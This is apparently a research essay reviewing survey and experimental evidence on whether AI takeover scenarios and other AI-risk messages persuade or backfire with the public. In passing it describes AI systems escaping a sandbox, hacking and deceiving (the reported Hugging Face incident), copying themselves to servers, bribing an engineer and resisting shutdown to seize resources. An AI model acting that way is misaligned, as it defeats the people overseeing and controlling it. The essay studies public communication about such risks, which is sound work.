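People's answers vary from one moment to the next, so some people will lower their estimates even after a message that has no effect. Suppose 800 people all vaguely think P(doom) is around 20%. Each time someone asks, a quarter of them say 10%, half say 20% and a quarter say 30%, regardless of what they said before. They answer once, read a scenario that doesn't influence them, and answer again. On average, 250 people will give a lower number the second time, 250 will give a higher one and 300 will give the same one. An advocate who saw only the 250 lower answers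 might conclude that the scenario had backfired on nearly a third of its readers.

Dividing these imaginary people by their first answer makes the results even more misleading.

| First answer | People | Average second answer | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20% | +10 points |
| 20% | 400 | 20% | none |
| 30% | 200 | 20% | −10 points |

People who happened to give an unusually high or low answer the first time were likely to give a more typical one the second time, which makes it look as if the scenario persuaded the sceptics and put off the most worried readers.

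In AI Impacts' poll, 15% of people lowered their P(doom) after reading an argument for AI risk, but some of them would probably have done so without reading anything. Researchers can therefore establish backlash only if estimates fall more among people who read a scenario than in a control group that doesn't.

Comparing averages can also hide backlash. If a scenario raised half its readers' estimates by five points and lowered the other half's by five, the average would not change. To detect this, researchers would have to measure something like scepticism beforehand, then compare sceptics who read the scenario with sceptics who didn't.

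### Why a story might lower belief

A scenario gives a sceptical reader more to attack than an abstract argument does. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance of happening. Most readers won't do that calculation, but they may notice the weakest step, think of a rebuttal and remember the rebuttal better than the story.

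Rejecting a story can even be a good reason to lower P(doom), if the reader takes it to be the best that advocates can offer. Suppose she thinks a takeover has a 20% chance of happening. She also thinks that advocates would have an 80% chance of being able to describe a convincing route if a takeover were coming, and a 40% chance if it weren't. She then reads their scenario and finds it unconvincing. By Bayes' rule, her P(doom) should fall to

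(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 8%.

An abstract argument carries less of this risk, because she can still suppose that somebody has worked out the details.

Readers may also dismiss a takeover scenario because it reminds them of a fictional film. They may then trust whoever presents it less, including on other subjects. Fear may also make people hostile. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Janis and Feshbach identified several defensive reactions to messages that cause anxiety. People may stop paying attention, turn on the person delivering the message, or deny that the threat is important.

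A later theory, the extended parallel process model, predicts when this will happen. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people who feel threatened tend to deal with the danger if they believe they can do something effective. If they feel powerless, they tend to deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the message or playing down the threat. Unlike a smoker, who can stop smoking, an ordinary reader of a takeover scenario can't retrain a dangerous AI or shut down a data centre, so the theory gives advocates some reason to worry.

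### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives an idea of how often people object that AI catastrophe is implausible. The research group asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

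| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only 23.4% directly said that AI would not cause extinction. Adding everyone who mentioned human control, science fiction, or AI's limited abilities or lack of a body would bring the total to at most 41%, since some people may have given several of these reasons. This range is equivalent to between 7% and 13% of everyone surveyed, including those who agreed with the statement.

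The most common objection was about priorities. The wording probably encouraged it by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, and others thought climate change was more urgent. A takeover scenario that didn't mention other dangers might avoid this objection, but it wouldn't persuade someone who believes AI is dangerous but thinks climate change should come first.

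Only ten respondents mentioned science fiction. In Rethink Priorities' online discussion of the results, one reader suggested that this could be important for campaigners who worry about sounding like a film. But the statement respondents rejected has no plot, and a story in which an AI hides its intentions and copies itself onto other computers might remind many more people of science fiction. The researchers also counted only what people wrote, so someone who was thinking of *The Terminator* but wrote "that won't happen" would not have been counted under science fiction.

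People's stated reasons are not necessarily why they disagree. Rethink Priorities points out that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may come up with an explanation when asked. They may also have several objections, so that answering one changes nothing. One respondent didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI. If a scenario explained that the AI had already copied itself elsewhere, he might change his mind, or he might decide that nuclear war is a bigger problem anyway. Researchers could test whether answering this objection changes minds by giving an answer to a random half of the people who hold it.

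The analysis also leaves out why people agreed with the statement. Some of them may have thought extinction very unlikely but still worth preventing. In the online discussion, David Moss, who wrote the analysis, gave a better measure of disbelief. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 13% of people put the probability of extinction from AI at zero, about 30% put it between 0% and 4%, and the median was 15%. Nobody had shown them a takeover scenario, so their doubts cannot be backlash against one.

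### Dire warnings about climate change

The best-known evidence that frightening messages can backfire comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They proposed that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by denying the warming.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In one, 97 undergraduates read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations' climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the others read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they strongly believed in a just world. Those who read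 about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

The other experiment had 45 participants. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. Both groups also watched a video in which global warming endangers innocent children. Those who had unscrambled the hopeful sentences were more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

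Both halves watched the video, so the difference between them is evidence about the effect of the sentences. The video could have reduced scepticism in both halves, but by less among people who had been reminded of a just world. The experiment with the two endings is better evidence about messages, but the solutions could have caused part of the gap by making people less sceptical. A third group that read no climate article would have helped to separate this effect from backlash.

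Both experiments were also very small. By the formula for detectable differences, the comparison of the two endings could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 SD or more, and the comparison of the two sets of sentences only differences of about 0.84 SD or more. The published effects, if real, are therefore likely to be exaggerated.

Feinberg and Willer later agreed that their studies were too small, and with two colleagues they proposed replications involving 6,860 people (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*). According to the proposal, the original studies found that among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism if they made the problem seem unsolvable, but reduced it if they made the problem seem solvable. This is more precise than the usual claim that fear backfires.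 If it is right, a takeover scenario in which humanity loses whatever it does would be more likely to backfire than one that also shows how people could prevent the disaster. *AI 2027* has an ending of each kind.

Larger climate studies have mostly found small gains or no change. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between political parties. In five separate replications with a total of 3,216 people, the same researchers found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuaded anyone, which isn't evidence that the strategies backfired.

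Stronger language did not backfire in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which had 10,527 participants. Some read that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and others read that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The two messages worked equally well. Both were more effective among people with less trust in climate scientists and people on the political right, who might have seemed most likely to react against them. This result may not apply to AI takeover scenarios, because a sentence about a crisis is much less frightening than a story about extinction.

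The effects of fear can also fail to replicate. FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a repeat of an experiment that used fear or humour to communicate climate risks. The researchers used the same materials and a similar sample but could not reproduce the main effects.

### A test in 63 countries

The strongest evidence for backlash comes from a much larger experiment but is limited to some people and some outcomes. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention was an illustrated "doom and gloom" text warning that rising seas had distracted people from worse and closer dangers.

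The frightening text increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other intervention. It did not detectably reduce average belief in climate change or average support for climate policies, but it did seem to reduce policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and 65 on a 100-point scale.

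Takeover scenarios could backfire for more people than this text did. The average belief in climate change was 85.7, so relatively few people were in the range where the text backfired. Most people are much less sure that AI will cause a catastrophe, as the median estimate of 15% suggests. But the two scales measure different things, and someone who doubts climate change after decades of public argument may be more defensive than someone who has hardly thought about AI.

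The way Vlasceanu and colleagues identified the doubters also has a weakness. They measured belief only after the intervention, then estimated each person's earlier belief by subtracting the intervention's estimated effect. This works well if the text affected people with similar beliefs in similar ways, but if it made some of them more sceptical and others less so, the calculation could put them in the wrong part of the scale. Vlasceanu and colleagues also examined 11 interventions and four outcomes across the whole range of belief, so there were many opportunities for an apparent reversal to arise by chance. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers predicted this particular reversal and measured belief before the intervention.

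People who read the frightening text also planted fewer trees. Participants could have up to eight real trees planted by working through pages of numbers, one tree per page. The text might have made readers feel that individual effort was futile, as some critics of doom-laden messages predict. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have just wanted to finish the survey. Some negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, so impatience may not fully explain the drop.

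### Fear in health campaigns

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises a decades-long dispute among health researchers about frightening messages. Opponents think these messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, while supporters think they improve attitudes, intentions and behavior. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors them, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

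*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages about vaccination generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information. Only one of the studies measured behavior. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a frightening element and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

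Vaccination campaigns have two advantages over takeover scenarios, though. Their audiences already know that diseases kill people, and those audiences can protect themselves by getting a vaccine. The favourable results make it unlikely that fear by itself turns people against a message, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when the threat sounds far-fetched and the audience has no obvious way to reduce it.

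### Killer robots and science fiction

Political scientists have tested whether reminders of science fiction affect opinions about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners against these weapons often call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. If the association with science fiction made people stop taking the danger seriously, the name could hurt the campaign.

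Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found neither effect in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They report on Good Authority, a political science site, that opposition to the weapons did not depend on whether the survey called them "killer robots". They also asked participants which science fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about the weapons and half after. The order made no significant difference overall, but with 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.18 SD.

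People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they answered the questions about films first. If science fiction made the danger seem silly, we would expect these fans to be less opposed. Nobody was assigned to watch science fiction, so the difference between fans and other people may have causes besides the films, but the order of the questions seems to have mattered only for fans.

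In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was also the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it neutrally. She concluded that people fear these weapons because of what they are, not because of their name.

Similarly, in the earlier experiment, pictures of menacing AIs from films had no detectable effect on support for developing AI. Together, these studies make it less likely that a warning loses credibility merely because it resembles science fiction. But neither a name nor a picture requires people to believe a long chain of unlikely events, and a robot that shoots people is easier to imagine than software that takes over a government.

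### The evidence on AI

Nobody has established that AI takeover scenarios cause backlash. The best evidence on AI suggests the opposite, although it comes from messages with less detail. Compared with control groups, people who read Hoes and Gilardi's headlines saw AI as more capable of catastrophe, and people who read the Slate Star Codex essays were more concerned. The clearest fall in P(doom) came in AI Impacts' first round, when people read objections alongside the arguments.

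These averages do not rule out backlash among sceptics, which Vlasceanu and colleagues' results make a realistic possibility. A takeover scenario also contains more claims to doubt than a headline or essay does. Still, most of the dire messages in other fields either helped a little or did nothing, so a sceptic who reads a far-fetched scenario is more likely to keep the same opinion than to become more sceptical.

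Testing this properly would take a large experiment. If P(doom) answers have an SD of 25 points and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, detecting an average fall of two points would take about 880 people in each of the scenario and control groups. If the scenario lowered estimates by two points among only a fifth of its readers and had no effect on the rest, the average fall would be 0.4 points, and the experiment would need about 22,000 people in each group.

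Recruiting only sceptics would avoid much of that dilution, but their P(doom) has little room to fall. Someone who starts at 2% can't lower it by more than two points, however ridiculous the scenario seems. Researchers would also have to ask these people how much they trust the speaker and whether they would listen to another warning about AI, because a bad story could change those answers without changing their P(doom).

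## Do takeover messages work better than messages about everyday harms?

Even if a takeover scenario does no harm, a campaign could waste money on it if a message about jobs or children would persuade more people. The Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, tested short messages of both kinds in October 2025. It worked with Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

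Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the three organisations, wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

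Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People tended to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract says it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

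### What the ranking measures

MaxDiff prevents people from rating every message highly, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across nearly 16,000 sets. So the ranking of those 18 sentences is probably reliable.

The test only ranks the messages against each other, though. A message scores about zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often. Because people pick a best and a worst from every set, some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would make people want to act. The sets were random, but nobody was assigned to a single message and there was no control group, so the test can't show how much the existential risk messages moved people, if at all.

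People were also judging the messages rather than acting on them, and they may find a message compelling without being moved by it, as with the argument about music in AI Impacts' poll. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups raise a similar doubt about jobs, their winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to jobs as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

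Each theme was also represented by only three messages. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that its theme's average rises to zero without it. Different existential risk messages might have changed the existential risk theme's position too.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do worse. But they were arguing for campaigns about everyday harms, and they wrote both sets of messages.

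### Topic and concreteness

The paper concludes that tangible messages work better than abstract ones. But messages about jobs and messages about extinction differ in topic as well as concreteness, and either difference could explain the result. The sentences below, which are not from the test, show how a researcher could separate the two.

| | General warning | Specific account |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI could put many people out of work. | An insurer replaces 400 claims handlers with AI agents in one summer. |
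| Takeover | AI could escape human control. | An AI copies itself to rented servers, earns money and bribes an engineer to keep it running. |

The table's rows differ in topic and its columns in concreteness. Advocates of takeover scenarios claim that, within the bottom row, a specific account persuades better than a general warning. That could be true even if both persuade less than any message about everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues describe their existential risk messages as appeals about "diffuse or long-term threats", and a message of one or two sentences has no room for a chain of events. Their test therefore gives no estimate for specific takeover scenarios, the bottom right-hand cell.

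Concreteness does not explain the order of the themes very well either. Mental health and inequality are everyday harms, yet both scored lower than weapons of mass destruction, which hardly anybody has experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the score for weapons. If so, the scores depended on current news as well as on how close a theme was to people's lives.

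### Why extinction might be a hard subject

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about existential risk performed poorly. They say these are inferences from research on other topics, and the message test did not examine any of them.

One possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and put the reminder out of mind. People might therefore notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but dismiss it. However, the paper's main example of a story that did engage the public, the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, is also about death. And in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people take the possibility more seriously.

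Trippenbach and colleagues also think *AI 2027* is less persuasive because people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic. But the story might help people who can't picture what repeated doubling leads to, because it describes the process month by month, which an abstract argument doesn't. An experiment could easily test this by measuring what readers expect AI to be able to do by a given date.

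The last reason is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This fits the finding that stories about readers' own lives changed their attitudes to satellite security. But Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film depicting a nuclear war that had not happened, with influencing public opinion and policy. They explain that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. This distinction is reasonable, and it suggests that a takeover scenario should start from something that has already happened.

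### Where takeover ranks among people's worries

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools about reasoning. In October 2025, participants saw 16 concerns about AI in random order and rated how concerned they were about each, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The table shows how some of the concerns ranked.

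| Rank of 16 | Concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Loss of jobs |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AIs |
| 13 | Superintelligence |
| 15 | Relationships with AIs |
| 16 | Suffering of AIs |

Average concern about superintelligence was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as it was for every other item except the suffering of AIs. Many neighbouring items scored too closely to rank reliably, so the gap between the top three concerns and the bottom twelve is more certain than the exact order.

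Ceding control and superintelligence both involve humans losing power to machines, but they ranked six places apart. The longer description of ceding control mentioned advertising and YouTube recommendations, which people know. The definition of superintelligence began by calling it a "hypothetical scenario", and none of the other 15 definitions used the word "hypothetical". Either the danger itself or the wording could have lowered superintelligence's rank.

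Rankings like this also vary a lot between surveys. Relationships with AIs came second to last here, but in Seismic's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%). Worrying about something is also different from responding to a message about it.

The Clearer Thinking study also included a small experiment that varied the detail but not the topic. It randomly assigned 200 people to see only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and 203 to see a longer description with examples as well. The longer text on superintelligence used a thought experiment about a billion AIs, each smarter than any human, working towards one goal. If the goal were to make as much money as possible, they would try to prevent anyone from stopping them and might take over every resource on the planet. This is an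 abstract argument rather than a takeover scenario, but it explains much more than the definition.

Across all 16 concerns, people who saw the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to support Travis M.'s conclusion that detailed framing doesn't increase concern. The median person's average concern was 2.63 and three-quarters of people were above 2, which implies an SD of about 0.9 if the answers are roughly bell-shaped. The confidence interval for the difference is then about −0.04 to 0.32 points. The best estimate, about 0.16 SD, is slightly larger than the advantage of victim stories in Ward's study. The report gives no separate figure for superintelligence, where the extra explanation might have mattered more or less than it did for deepfakes.

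### A randomised trial in Britain

A trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, is better evidence about what makes people willing to act than a ranking of worries. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, describes it as a randomised, preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

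The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index is scaled relative to the most mobilising harm. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is a much better measure than a stated intention. But the post doesn't break down the signatures by harm, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction produced fewer of them.

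Jobs beat extinction or superintelligence in all three studies, which used different methods and covered two countries, so Trippenbach and colleagues' result is unlikely to be just an accident of wording. But the British trial has the same confound as theirs. Data centres already use water and electricity, so that harm differs from extinction in both topic and timing. The trial found that people were more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Takeover stories are usually meant to frighten people. One about a company that ignored its own safety team might also make them angry, but the finding about anger is a correlation, so provoking anger may not make people more willing to act.

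The post also compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with opposition to a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people joined the protest, a march through London, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the data centre. But marching takes much more effort than signing a petition, and the petitioners were defending their own town.

Social Change Lab is not neutral about AI advocacy. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included plans to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations on messaging, and its founder used to work with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. But it does not appear to have had a stake in which harm made the most effective message.

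### Using everyday harms to introduce catastrophe

Campaigners can combine everyday harms and catastrophe in one message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing consultancy Engagious, describes a script that started with everyday harms and worked up to catastrophe. In July and August 2026, Engagious played it to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they were hearing.

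The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then covered future dangers, including AI threatening humans "all-by-itself", and ended with proposals for regulation. In the July round, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

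For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident, known as the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

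Of all the message tests, this one comes closest to addressing the sceptics' question about how a takeover would happen. It describes a real incident in which an AI took some of the early steps in a takeover scenario, whereas readers of *AI 2027* have to imagine those steps. *The Day After* could also build on a real event, the bombing of Hiroshima.

The evidence is weak, however. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear the executives or the incident, and it reports neither scores nor the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes,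 or the different participants, might have helped. Engagious did not test the script without the opening on everyday harms, so it is unclear whether people needed that opening.

### Mobilised for what?

Someone worried about takeover could accept all these results and still object that a message about jobs might lead people to demand the wrong policies. Retraining schemes and age limits for chatbots would do little to keep a superintelligent AI under control.

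Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about harms such as chatbot-related suicides will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could produce only symbolic bans. The LessWrong post cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of concern about children and was later extended by the government to AI chatbots. But the post says its "least proven" claim is that everyday safeguards overlap with those for the most powerful AI, and a law extended from social media to chatbots is still some way from one that could stop a takeover.

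Existing experiments test only the first part of this chain. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation. Someone who wants to regulate AI because it uses too much electricity may have no opinion about whether companies should test it for dangerous abilities.

Engagious did ask about measures relevant to catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In the July round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This is encouraging for campaigners who would rather talk about jobs, since it suggests that people can support the measures without believing in a takeover. But everyone heard the whole script, so their support could have come from the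 everyday harms, the warnings of catastrophe or the appeal of the measures themselves.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a message about jobs, a takeover scenario or no message, then measure support for retraining schemes and pre-release safety tests separately. Reliably detecting a difference between 70% support for compulsory safety tests in one group and 75% in another would take about 1,250 people per group.

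## Does greater concern become support for regulation?

Most advocates who tell takeover stories want readers to support rules for AI as well as worry about it. Johanna Roniger tested whether worry leads to that support in her master's dissertation at Oxford. Her study of 1,200 Americans used three articles and a control group. All three articles covered how future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or they got out of control. One described only the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

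The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people per group, chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk at 1.

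Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level, and the hopeful one raised it most. But the three articles did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that hope works better than fear, though it could easily have missed a modest difference. The hopeful article increased support for regulation roughly as much as the others did, while raising perceived risk less.

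Roniger's explanation is that people also need to believe regulation would work. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, which should have favoured the fearful article. But people found the hopeful article more credible, and it made them more confident that regulation would work. This explanation is plausible, but people who already favour regulation will probably say it would work.

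The fearful article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, which fear increased and hope reduced. Perhaps hopeful readers thought the problem was manageable, which is a reason to regulate AI but also to keep building it. Support for a pause also had more room to rise than support for an agency. When Rethink Priorities asked similar questions in 2023, about 70% of Americans wanted an agency of this kind, but only 51% supported a pause.

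Roniger wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable, but with only one article per emotion, she could not isolate the effect of the emotion. The hopeful article described work to reduce the risks, so its readers learned about possible remedies as well as becoming more hopeful. Using several articles for each emotion would have helped. Roniger also warned that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses. None of her articles was a takeover scenario, and she suggested testing sample scenarios against analogies and technical explanations.

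### A crisis with China

A few small experiments have presented participants with a vivid AI crisis. In one pilot, 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in various ways over the next 100 years. About half, chosen at random, first imagined being the American president. In the scenario, advisers reported that a Chinese AI was rapidly improving itself and that China planned to give it control of Chinese systems, including the military, within days or weeks. The national security team unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and participants had to decide whether to authorise it.

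| US–China cooperation in the next 100 years | Estimate without the crisis | Estimate after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

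All four estimates were higher in the crisis group, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.04. But the same people made all four estimates, so the results are not independent confirmations. Predicting cooperation is also different from supporting it. Someone might expect a frightening crisis to force the two governments into a treaty she would oppose.

*Mikko's Shortform*, by a LessWrong user, describes two further experiments on support for cooperation, with 39 and 40 people in the United States. The 40-person experiment used the crisis. The 39-person experiment asked people whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, until most concluded that nobody should have it. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

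These results rule out very little. If the 40 people were split evenly, the smallest difference the crisis experiment could reliably detect was

2.8 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.89 SD.

J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for researchers running randomised trials, gives 0.8 SD as a rule of thumb for a large effect. On a yes-or-no question that divides opinion fairly evenly, the SD of the answers is about 0.5, according to the World Bank, so an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a swing of about 44 percentage points or more.

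Support for cooperation was also too high to rise much. On a seven-point scale, agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI averaged above 6, so it could rise by less than 1 point. If the standard deviation was 1.2 points, which is a guess, the smallest detectable rise was about 1.1 points. One reader commented that people would probably agree just as strongly that no country should have sole control of anything.

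In the crisis, nine of the ten conservatives authorised the strike, compared with two of the ten liberals. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, even in groups this small. Yet the two groups' attitudes to cooperation did not differ significantly. A scenario in which a foreign rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may lead some readers to support force and others negotiation, even if all take the danger seriously.

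### Warnings about jobs

Much larger experiments have tested the link between concern and policy support with warnings about automation. Menon and Zhang assigned 2,440 participants to a control group or to read a forecast that AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates caused no extra alarm, and that people who read any of the forecasts were, on average, more concerned about job losses than the control group but no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

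UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is less consistent. It first describes people given earlier dates as slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible. The survey took place in March 2024, less than two years before 2026. An early date in a takeover scenario might similarly make the danger feel closer but the story harder to believe.

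Effects on policy support are often harder to detect than effects on concern. Suppose a message raises concern by 0.2 SD, and each additional SD of concern raises support for regulation by 0.3 SD. If the message affects support only through concern, support rises by just 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 SD. An experiment would need about 390 people per group to detect the rise in concern reliably, but about 4,360 per group to detect the rise in support. Menon and Zhang had roughly 610 per group, so their result does not rule out a weak link between concern and support for regulation.

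A larger experiment did find an effect on policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly gave some of them an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, written as if by a politician. They then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene, and why. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The table shows the differences from that group in percentage points.

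| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

These results may not conflict with Menon and Zhang's. A rise of 6.7 points from 64% is about 0.14 SD, and a comparison between two of Menon and Zhang's groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or larger. An important difference, though, is that Menon and Zhang's participants read a forecast, whereas the pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers. It therefore gave people a remedy as well as a reason to worry, and it made the politician's preferred answer obvious, so demand effects could have contributed.

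The pessimistic statement had a less distinctive effect on support for specific policies. When people chose from nine measures, all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar, small amounts. The optimistic statement did so even though it reduced the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene at all. The statements differed more clearly in their effect on support for taxing robots, which was higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one. A message can therefore convince people that something must be done without persuading them to support the particular measure an advocate wants.

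Support also rarely led to action. Battiston and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition on Change.org, with a choice of optimistic, pessimistic and balanced versions. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the whole sample did. Measuring only stated intentions would have greatly overestimated how many people a campaign could mobilise.

### When people say they have changed their minds

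In a pilot study, Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, directly whether a short text had changed their opinion. Each participant read one of four texts, which Wilson describes as randomly assigned. 79% said their concern had increased, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

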